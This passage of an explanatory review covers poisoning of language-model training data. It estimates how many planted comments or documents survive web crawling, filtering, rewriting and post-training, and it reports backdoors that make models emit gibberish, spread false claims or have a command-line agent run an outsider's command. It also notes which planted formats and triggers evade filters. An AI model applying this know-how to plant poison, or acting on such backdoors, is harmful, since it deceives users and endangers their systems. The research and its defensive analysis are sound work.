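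Some crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one that behaves like a browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. It was all either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

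The separation exists for security reasons unrelated to language models, but it also protects the models well. It does not cover all paid content. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and adverts that a publisher places itself, because the publisher controls them. A sponsored article is ordinary text on an ordinary page, so an extraction program would have no obvious reason to drop it.

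### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text, using 257 to 310 pages for each type of attack, all of which had already passed the filters. They split each page into paragraphs and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting almost eliminated text that looked unnatural. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and answers that repeated the question in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. For a backdoor meant to produce harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger in only 6.7%. Without the trigger, the model would have nothing to connect the harmful behaviour to.

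Rewriting pages before training hinders backdoors much more than planted opinions. The backdoor that took 250 documents used a trigger followed by gibberish. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, and the survival rate for random characters held, getting 250 such documents through would take about 16 million attempted pages instead of 190,000. For a planted opinion, the number would rise only to about 290,000. Developers instruct the rewriting model to keep the meaning, so it is likely to keep a fluent sentence that is false or slanted.

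Graf and colleagues tested only one rewriting model and one set of instructions. Developers who rewrite pages also often train on the originals. Ai2's pretraining mix for Olmo 3 consists of original web text, so rewriting did not protect the model at that stage.

### Defences at collection and filtering

The estimate is a product of several terms, so a defense that stops nine in ten planted comments, at any stage of the pipeline, means the attacker must plant ten times as many to get the same number into the training set. Graf and colleagues propose several defenses but don't measure how well any of them would work.

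The most obvious defense is to treat comments separately from the page they appear on. A developer could remove them before filtering or filter them separately, so that a bad comment doesn't enter the corpus just because the article is good. Some of the software already exists. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura includes comments by default but lets users turn this off. Developers would lose some useful text, because readers' comments include corrections and good explanations.

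Changing the comment setting looks safer than switching extraction programs. Li and colleagues found that the choice among the three programs made little difference on general benchmarks but a large difference on questions about tables. A model trained partly on table-heavy pages scored 11.9 on those questions when Resiliparse had extracted the pages and 1.6 when jusText had, because jusText tends to delete tables.

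Developers could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. They would have to identify these pages before extracting the text, while the page's code still shows the comment form. This would be difficult for developers who start from text that another project has already extracted, as Ai2 did for part of its crawl data. The article would also get less weight along with its comments, which seems harsh on small blogs and local newspapers. Filtering only the comments would do less damage.

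Another proposal is to compare successive crawls of the same page and flag comments that have appeared since the last visit. This would catch the sudden wave of similar comments across many sites that an automated campaign would produce. It can't help with pages the crawler hasn't visited before, and 783 million of the 2.16 billion pages in the December crawl were at new addresses. Genuine readers also comment after an article is published, so a new comment justifies a closer look but isn't enough reason to delete the page.

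Website owners can reduce the first term by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress appeared on 85% of the comment-bearing pages in the larger count, so a change to its default settings could reduce the term more than thousands of site owners acting separately. Site owners already have a reason to want less spam that doesn't depend on their views about language models.

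### Smaller languages

Graf and colleagues expect models for smaller languages to be more exposed to planted text, but HalfLife doesn't test this. It uses an English pipeline, which discards most pages in other languages, so its results don't show how a Latvian or Swahili pipeline would treat a planted comment.

The best evidence comes from Wikipedia. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their snapshot analysis for 35 other languages, 22 editions were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated success rate ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing of the snapshot more predictable. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had success rates close to the English one. Multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English models do, so this weakness affects more of their training data.

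In Ai2's pool of ten billion documents, 250 planted web pages would make up 0.0000025% of the total. In a corpus of a million documents, they would make up 0.025%, ten thousand times as much. The smaller corpus is therefore much easier to poison if the effect of planted text depends on its share of the corpus, but no easier if the effect depends only on the number of planted documents, as with the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

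## How many planted documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to plant a fixed share of a model's training data. This made large models look safe, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would therefore need to plant more documents. The share was 0.1% in a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others, which Souly and colleagues used as their main point of comparison.

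A common rule, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule calls for 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion parameters. To control 0.1% of the text, an attacker would have to plant 12 million tokens in the first corpus and 260 million in the second. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 3.6 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

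### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran each combination three times. Half of the models trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Across all runs, the training text ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens.

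The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

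The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with what the older assumption would require. The last row is only a calculation, because nobody in this study trained a model on that much text.

| Training run | 0.1% of the corpus | 420,000 tokens as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | 0.0035% |
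| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| A six-trillion-token corpus | 6 billion tokens | 0.000007% |

The number varies somewhat with model size. In Anthropic's published charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor. The larger models therefore seem to need slightly fewer documents than the small ones, and their runs with 100 documents may have stopped just short of success.

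The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution by extra clean text, but model size was fixed in these runs. Over this fourfold range, at least, extra clean text did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger.

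A fourfold range is narrow, however. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times larger than the biggest corpus in the study. That is about 850 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model, while Souly and colleagues never went above 40. A small model trained on a very large corpus is therefore well outside what they tested. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

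### Density, order and fine-tuning

To test other conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

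A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When a batch held many poisoned examples, the attack needed somewhat more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the model learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Text scattered across the web would rarely be this concentrated in a batch, so a real attacker would probably need fewer examples.

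Those four batches were enough whether the team inserted them a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway, or almost at the end, as long as the learning rate was the same. Having already trained on a lot of clean text did not protect the model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor over at least 1,700 steps. The rate varied with how the poison had been mixed in, but three test cases were too few to explain the differences.

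Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the results. If S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples, the fit was

S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^β · ln n does. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, and β, the number of poisoned examples, has to rise by only three to four to offset that. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so this one summarizes their experiments and shouldn't be extrapolated to trillions of tokens.

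The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But with 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

A falling learning rate also limits the advantage of late text. Poisoned examples placed at the end of Llama's fine-tuning worked well at a constant learning rate if there were at least 100 of them, but failed when the rate fell steadily towards zero. Ai2 lowers the rate this way during midtraining, so the last documents in that stage probably have little effect, even though the stage as a whole has a large one.

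### A theory in which share matters

A theoretical paper from September 2026 seems at first to contradict the constant count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much a model's general quality suffers as the poison rate, ε, grows. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an otherwise identical clean model, and find that it roughly follows a power law:

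Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

The experiments used five OLMo-style models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on about 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poison was a trigger followed by gibberish or French text. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

That is odd, because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where small changes to the parameters barely raise it. If poison moves the parameters in proportion to its share of the data, the error rises with the square of that share, so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth version of this theory allows only whole-number exponents.

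Their alternative is a regression problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has P unknown coefficients and D examples, each informative about only one coefficient. The probability that a clean example exceeds size t falls as t^(−q), so a few rare, large examples carry much of the information. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more of the rare clean information but also lets each poisoned example do more harm, and the best cap balances these two effects.

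The result depends on how many examples there are for each coefficient:

- **Few examples per coefficient.** The extra error is about K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ². With the best cap, it is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- **Many examples per coefficient.** The extra error is about (A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)². With the best cap, it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when examples are scarce, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage only tenfold. When examples are plentiful, the exponent is 1, and the same cut reduces the damage a hundredfold.

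When examples are scarce, one poisoned example can badly distort a coefficient because there are few clean ones to outweigh it. The damage then depends on how many coefficients the poison affects, which is close to the number of poisoned examples if the number of coefficients is fixed. When examples are plentiful, every coefficient receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the damage depends on the share that are poisoned.

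A rare trigger resembles a coefficient with no clean examples, which may help explain why a small number of planted documents can create a backdoor. But this is only an analogy. Both formulas use the poison rate, and in the theory, adding clean data while the number of coefficients stays fixed eventually moves the problem into the second regime. Souly and colleagues saw no such change over the range they tested.

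The OLMo-style experiments do not test the constant count either, because Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text, not whether the trigger worked. A perfect backdoor could leave that measure almost unchanged. They also used higher poison rates than most attack studies and caution that the power law may fail at very low rates. The paper therefore limits the constant count to describing how a model learns a narrow association, since general damage from bad text can still depend on its share of the training data.

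### False claims that other text contradicts

Training data contains a large body of accurate medical writing, which can offset a false claim. For a *Nature Medicine* paper published in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

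That dose is 0.001% of the corpus and contains about two and a half times as many tokens as the 250 backdoor documents. The effect was much weaker than the backdoor's, but it needed no trigger and could reach anyone who asked about the subject. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the checker caught 91.9% of harmful answers and that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

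Alber and colleagues also estimated that attacking a version of Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, according to a passage quoted by TechSpot. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the planted articles' share of the training data. If it depended on their number instead, 2,000 would be enough. Writing the extra articles would add little to the cost, but getting 40,000 past a developer's filters would be much harder than getting 2,000 past them.

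The brand-preference experiments by Graf and colleagues offer a better way to compare the two explanations. They planted short statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, with no trigger, and checked how often the base model preferred the favoured company in comparisons it had not seen. They report the results by planted share of training tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into numbers of planted tokens. Each cell below gives that number, followed by the increase in preference over a clean model, in percentage points.

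| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000: +3.0 | 260,000: +9.5 | 2.6 million: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000: +4.7 | 600,000: +16.0 | 6 million: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000: +6.5 | 1.0 million: +15.1 | 10.4 million: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000: +11.1 | 2.8 million: +17.6 | 28 million: +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000: +11.2 | 5.2 million: +18.7 | 52 million: +19.0 |

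The number of planted tokens predicts the results much better than their share of the training text. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text and its planted share was a tenth as large. If share determined the effect, each column would be roughly constant, but in the 0.001% column the effect nearly quadruples as the models grow. The 0.1% column is roughly constant, but it is weak evidence because the effect seems to level off at around 20 points.

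So the number of planted documents may matter for some opinions as well as for backdoors, though there are two reasons for caution. Graf and colleagues did not vary the amount of text at a fixed model size, so the larger models' faster learning could be masking some effect of dilution. Also, few web pages argue about whether Citroën is better than Renault, so this preference is more like a rare trigger than a claim about vaccines.

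At about 50 tokens per comment, 270,000 tokens is around 5,400 comments in the corpus. Given the survival rates for comments described earlier, someone would have to post about 140,000 comments for that many to remain. This would produce a ten-point shift, which later fine-tuning may largely remove.

Changing a well-known fact in a model takes many false statements. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained existing models on text that gave countries the wrong capitals. After 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both preferred the false one every time, and across eight models of up to 48 billion parameters, the false capital won at least 95.8% of direct comparisons.

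The effect was much smaller when the models had to apply what they had learned. In a guessing game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick the capital from eight cards. Training on false statements raised the rate at which the rule picked the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over matched training on true statements. A thousand statements were therefore enough to change the models' direct answers about a capital, but not most decisions based on that knowledge.

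These runs replaced true statements with false ones, so the new training text didn't contradict the false claims. *Layer of Truth* (2025), by Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, varied the share of false text during continued training, and false answers became more common as that share rose. Even at shares of 90% or more, the models gave the false answer only about 55% to 64% of the time. The change often came in sudden steps, and when all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. The share clearly mattered here, but a higher share normally also means more false text, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of the number of false documents.

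### A real narrative

Political narratives contain several claims, and a model may learn some of them without the others. Tian and Rizoiu examined a story from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, in which Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

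The researchers continued training a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The models described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183.

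A second experiment tested the number and the wording separately. Passages that paired the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" produced false arrest claims in 58% of answers, compared with 67% when they used the inflated figure of 183. Passages that used the inflated figure but described the cases as charges produced no false arrest claims. A planted narrative can therefore work even if every number in it is right, and a developer who checks only the figures would miss it.

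The 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training text, or about 4,500 tokens. That is a tiny amount of text but a very high share, and the models were trained on it after their original pretraining. If the effect depends on the number of passages, 100 short ones might be enough in a much larger corpus, but if it depends on their share, the same effect in Olmo 3's midtraining mix would take about 1.8 billion tokens. Tian and Rizoiu did not vary the amount of surrounding text, so their results fit either explanation. Repeating the experiment with increasing amounts of accurate reporting on the fires, while keeping the model and the 100 passages the same, would help to separate the two.

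## Whether planted content survives later training

Most of the effects described so far appeared in base models. Before release, developers usually post-train a model on data chosen more carefully than the web pages used in pretraining. Three teams have tested whether planted content survives this stage. Each team planted text in a pretraining corpus, trained models on it from scratch and then post-trained them on clean data. All three found effects that persisted, but two found opposite trends as model size increased.

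### Four planted behaviours

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, both on public conversations meant to make the models helpful and safe. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models.

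| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private instructions | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product to another, or a false fact to a true one | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

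The false facts were comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. "Persisted" here means only that the team could measure a difference from an unpoisoned model, so it applies both to a model that always produces gibberish and to one that slightly favours a brand of printer.

Although the jailbreak failed, the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had about 5% of the usual amount of training, were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. Another possible explanation is the choice of data. The planted harmful questions came from the same public dataset that supplied the safety training, so post-training showed the models safe answers to very similar questions but included nothing comparable to counter the incoherent text.

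The result also differs from that of an earlier study by Evan Hubinger and others, in which backdoors survived safety training. That team fine-tuned existing models on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker far more control than planting text on the web.

Because the gibberish backdoor was the strongest, Zhang and colleagues used it to look for the lowest effective poison rate. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens, which is about two and a half times the amount in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for a similar backdoor. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to raise the amount of poison needed for this behaviour very much, although gibberish is about the simplest output an attacker could want.

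### A preference that mostly fades

Graf and colleagues took three company comparisons from that experiment: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each, they planted 40 short questions and answers and kept 20 more for testing. They fine-tuned the models on the safety and chat portions of the data Ai2 used for Olmo 3, but did no preference training or reinforcement learning.

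The test swapped the company names in a sentence favouring one of them and checked which version the model rated as more likely. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size | Base model, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.01% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.001% planted |
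|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +5.5 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +3.3 | +2.3 |

At the highest poison rate, the smallest and largest base models both shifted by about 19 points. After fine-tuning, 40% of that shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference to the largest model after fine-tuning, with a shift of 2.3 points at the lowest rate and 2.6 at the highest.

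These small remainders are hard to interpret. The test has 60 comparisons, so changing one can move the score by up to 1.7 points, and Graf and colleagues give no error ranges. The decline with model size is clear at a poison rate of 0.1%, weaker at 0.01% and absent at 0.001%. Even at 0.1%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept more of the preference than the 709-million-parameter one.

The format of the planted text also affected how much of the effect survived. In the largest model, 2 to 3 points remained when the questions and answers were labelled as a chat or with a simple Q and A, but the effect vanished (−0.3 points) without labels. In the smallest model, the unlabelled version survived best, at 9 points.

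### A backdoor in an agent that runs commands

Planted content could do more damage in a model that can operate a computer than in one that prefers Citroën. Hu and colleagues built command-line agents, which turn a user's request into commands for the computer to run, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent run an outsider's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% planted.

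The clean post-training had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about working at a command line. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary type of file path that could appear in the user's request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release. The backdoor also worked with paths of this type that had never appeared in the planted text.

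Hu and colleagues had the agent answer each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. Their main measure counts the attack on a request as successful if any of the 32 answers contains the planted command. The results below are for the ordinary trigger after all three steps of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
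|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |

The best-of-32 figure (51.9%) is more relevant to an attacker who can wait, because a widely used agent will meet the trigger many times. The single-attempt figure (10.9%) is closer to the risk on one occasion. If every attempt at every request had the same 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.109)^32). The measured rate is much lower, partly because the three training runs differed and partly because some requests set off the backdoor far more readily than others.

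The rare trigger was much weaker. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 1.8% of single attempts. When each request was tried 32 times, it succeeded at least once for 10.5% of requests.

Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly affected the ordinary-trigger backdoor in the largest model. Its best-of-32 rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that the training tasks don't include the trigger, and without it the model doesn't issue the planted command, so reinforcement learning can't discourage it.

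### How little text was enough

The headline result required planting 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion probability estimated earlier for comments, an outsider would have to try commenting on about 385 million pages to get that many included. Someone who published the documents on their own sites would avoid the comment forms but still have to get past the filters.

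Hu and colleagues also report that the backdoor survived at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 of the 100 billion tokens, spread across 2,500 documents. This is close to the amount of text Souly and colleagues planted. But the test used only the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model and a single training run. Each request was tried 32 times. The attack succeeded at least once for 1.4% of requests, and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts overall (0.07%). The same requests without the trigger never produced the command, so the effect was probably real but tiny. Planting twenty times as many documents did not raise the share of requests with at least one success, which was 0.8%.

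With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five combinations of model and trigger that the team tried. With 2,500 documents and the ordinary trigger, it also never worked after post-training in the two smaller models. The 250-document result is consistent with the earlier finding that 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, because the documents here were about an eighth as long and had to teach a specific command. But 250 shouldn't be assumed to be enough for agents.

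### What ordinary tests and filters miss

Capability tests showed no sign of the backdoor. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the models with prose poison chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time and got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time. The clean model's rates were 64.6% and 11.9%.

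Watching for the planted command in normal use wouldn't have helped much either. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was removed from the attack requests.

Filtering the corpus is also harder than earlier experiments suggested. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their planted text as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could find by searching for their markers. Hu and colleagues later compared such transcripts with ordinary prose that states the planted rule as if it were a fact. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, prose succeeded for 92.7% of requests and transcripts for 3.2%. A filter that looks for chat-style transcripts would therefore miss the more effective form of planted text.

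Rewriting pages before training might work better, since it removed most triggers in the tests by Graf and colleagues. But those triggers were meaningless strings attached to a question. A rewriting model may be more likely to keep an ordinary file path in a technical document, and the rewriting tests didn't include one.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to defend against harm when the agent acts. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, so the software around it can restrict its permissions, run commands in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve the risky ones. These measures protect users even if the developer never finds the planted text, but they do not prevent slanted answers, which involve no command.

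### Why the trends run in opposite directions

The two experiments could support different forecasts for much larger models. Larger models kept less of a planted preference in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, which could suggest that scale solves the problem. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to carry out a planted command, and they expect this problem to be at least as severe at commercial scale.

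The two experiments overlap little in the model sizes they tested. Most of the decline in the preference happened below 709 million parameters, and the smallest agent had 600 million. At the sizes where the backdoor became strong, the preference was already close to zero and had little room to fall. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of preference in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and still found a bias after post-training, with no clear effect of size. Their result is evidence against a general rule that large models lose planted opinions.

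The comparisons before and after post-training are distorted in opposite directions. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its planted text and each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of format. Hu and colleagues tested their base models in a chat format that those models had not yet learned. In their largest model, the best-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during fine-tuning on clean data, because fine-tuning taught the model to behave like an agent and so let it act on a backdoor it had already learned. Their agent experiment therefore measures the backdoor's strength after fine-tuning, but not what share of it survived.

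The conflict may come partly from the difference between rating sentences and producing a command. A model can rate "Citroën is better" slightly above "Renault is better" and never write either sentence, whereas the agent has to write out the full command, which takes skill that larger models have more of. The choice between single attempts and best-of-32 doesn't explain the conflict, because success rises with size on both measures.

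Older research supports this explanation. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of how a fictional chatbot behaves, then tested whether the models behaved that way without seeing the description again. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. *Tell, don't show* (2023) cites a finding that training text with a similar meaning influences larger models more, while smaller ones respond more to matching strings of words. So planted prose that states a rule should work better in larger models, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

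The planted texts also differed in variety. Hu and colleagues spread the same rule over thousands of topics and many document styles. Graf and colleagues had only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At the highest poison rate, their largest model must have seen each text about 20,000 times. It may have learned the wording well without forming a general preference that would carry over to a chat.

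In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false facts by training it on 40,000 generated documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of web pages. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single text. The model usually kept plausible false beliefs when told that its training had been false, and even when another model argued against them over several turns. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much more fragile. The researchers tested the beliefs through argument within a conversation, and beliefs that survive argument might not survive further training.

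What the post-training data covers probably matters as well. Assistant training changes how a model answers all questions, including comparisons between companies, and might make its answers more balanced even if no example mentions Citroën. A trigger that never appears in the data avoids this effect. The failed jailbreak fits this account, because safety training covered the same kind of request. But a trigger alone doesn't guarantee that a behaviour lasts. Models with the rare trigger and those with the ordinary one went through the same clean post-training, and at the largest size their best-of-32 rates still differed about ninefold.

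Evidence suggests that the preference did not fade because of a general tendency of large models to forget more. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after common kinds of post-training and counted questions that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, studied seven models of up to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size. Supervised fine-tuning changed those models more than preference training did, which fits the small effect of preference training on the agent's backdoor. Both studies measured ordinary abilities and knowledge, which have far more support in the training data than a planted claim.

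The two trends most likely concern different things. One team measured how much of a slight bias remained, and the other measured how well a finished model could apply a rule it had read, an ability that improves as models become more capable. The 92.7% result makes the second trend look more certain than it is. The trend rests on three model sizes, and the runs at the two smaller sizes overlap. When Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with the rare trigger and gave each model a corpus suited to its size, the best-of-32 rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These results show no steady increase with model size, but each came from a single run, and the poison rate fell as the corpus grew.

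### Training that the experiments left out

All three teams went straight from pretraining to post-training. Many developers now add a midtraining stage in between, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage would affect planted content. Olmo 3's midtraining used as much text as the agent models' entire pretraining, so midtraining on that scale could weaken the effect of content planted earlier.

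Real post-training also uses more data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used about 16 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples as Hu and colleagues, and about 500 times as many reinforcement learning prompts. More training might remove more of the backdoor, but the type of training also seems to matter.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether backdoors in coding agents survive later training. They inserted a backdoor into existing open-weight models by fine-tuning, as a dishonest supplier could, then trained the models on clean programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test cases per model, the one-point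 changes mean little. The rates show no steady trend with model size.

This loss is much larger than one would expect from the agent experiment. It suggests that clean fine-tuning on closely related tasks can remove most of a backdoor, but it is also a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning to remove the rest. For a company that builds a coding agent on a downloaded model, a 7% success rate is still serious if an attacker can try repeatedly.

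Further training might even bring back something that post-training had suppressed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretraining behaviour when trained on new data, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. In their theory, this happens because new training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. It is unclear whether planted text would behave like part of the pretraining corpus or like a small dataset of its own. If it behaves like part of the corpus, a faded preference could return when a company adapts an open-weight assistant to its own documents. Zhang, Graf, Hu and their colleagues did not train the finished assistant or agent further, so their results don't show whether this happens.

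## Whether state media and propaganda networks already shape model answers

The experiments described so far measured the effects of text that researchers planted themselves. Governments have been filling the web with text for years, whether or not they had language models in mind, so its effects may already be visible in models that people use. Waight and colleagues looked for such effects in six studies, mostly about China. They argue that state-coordinated text is common in training data, that training on more of it makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government, and that commercial models answer as one would expect if they had learned from it. Only part of the evidence for this argument is causal.

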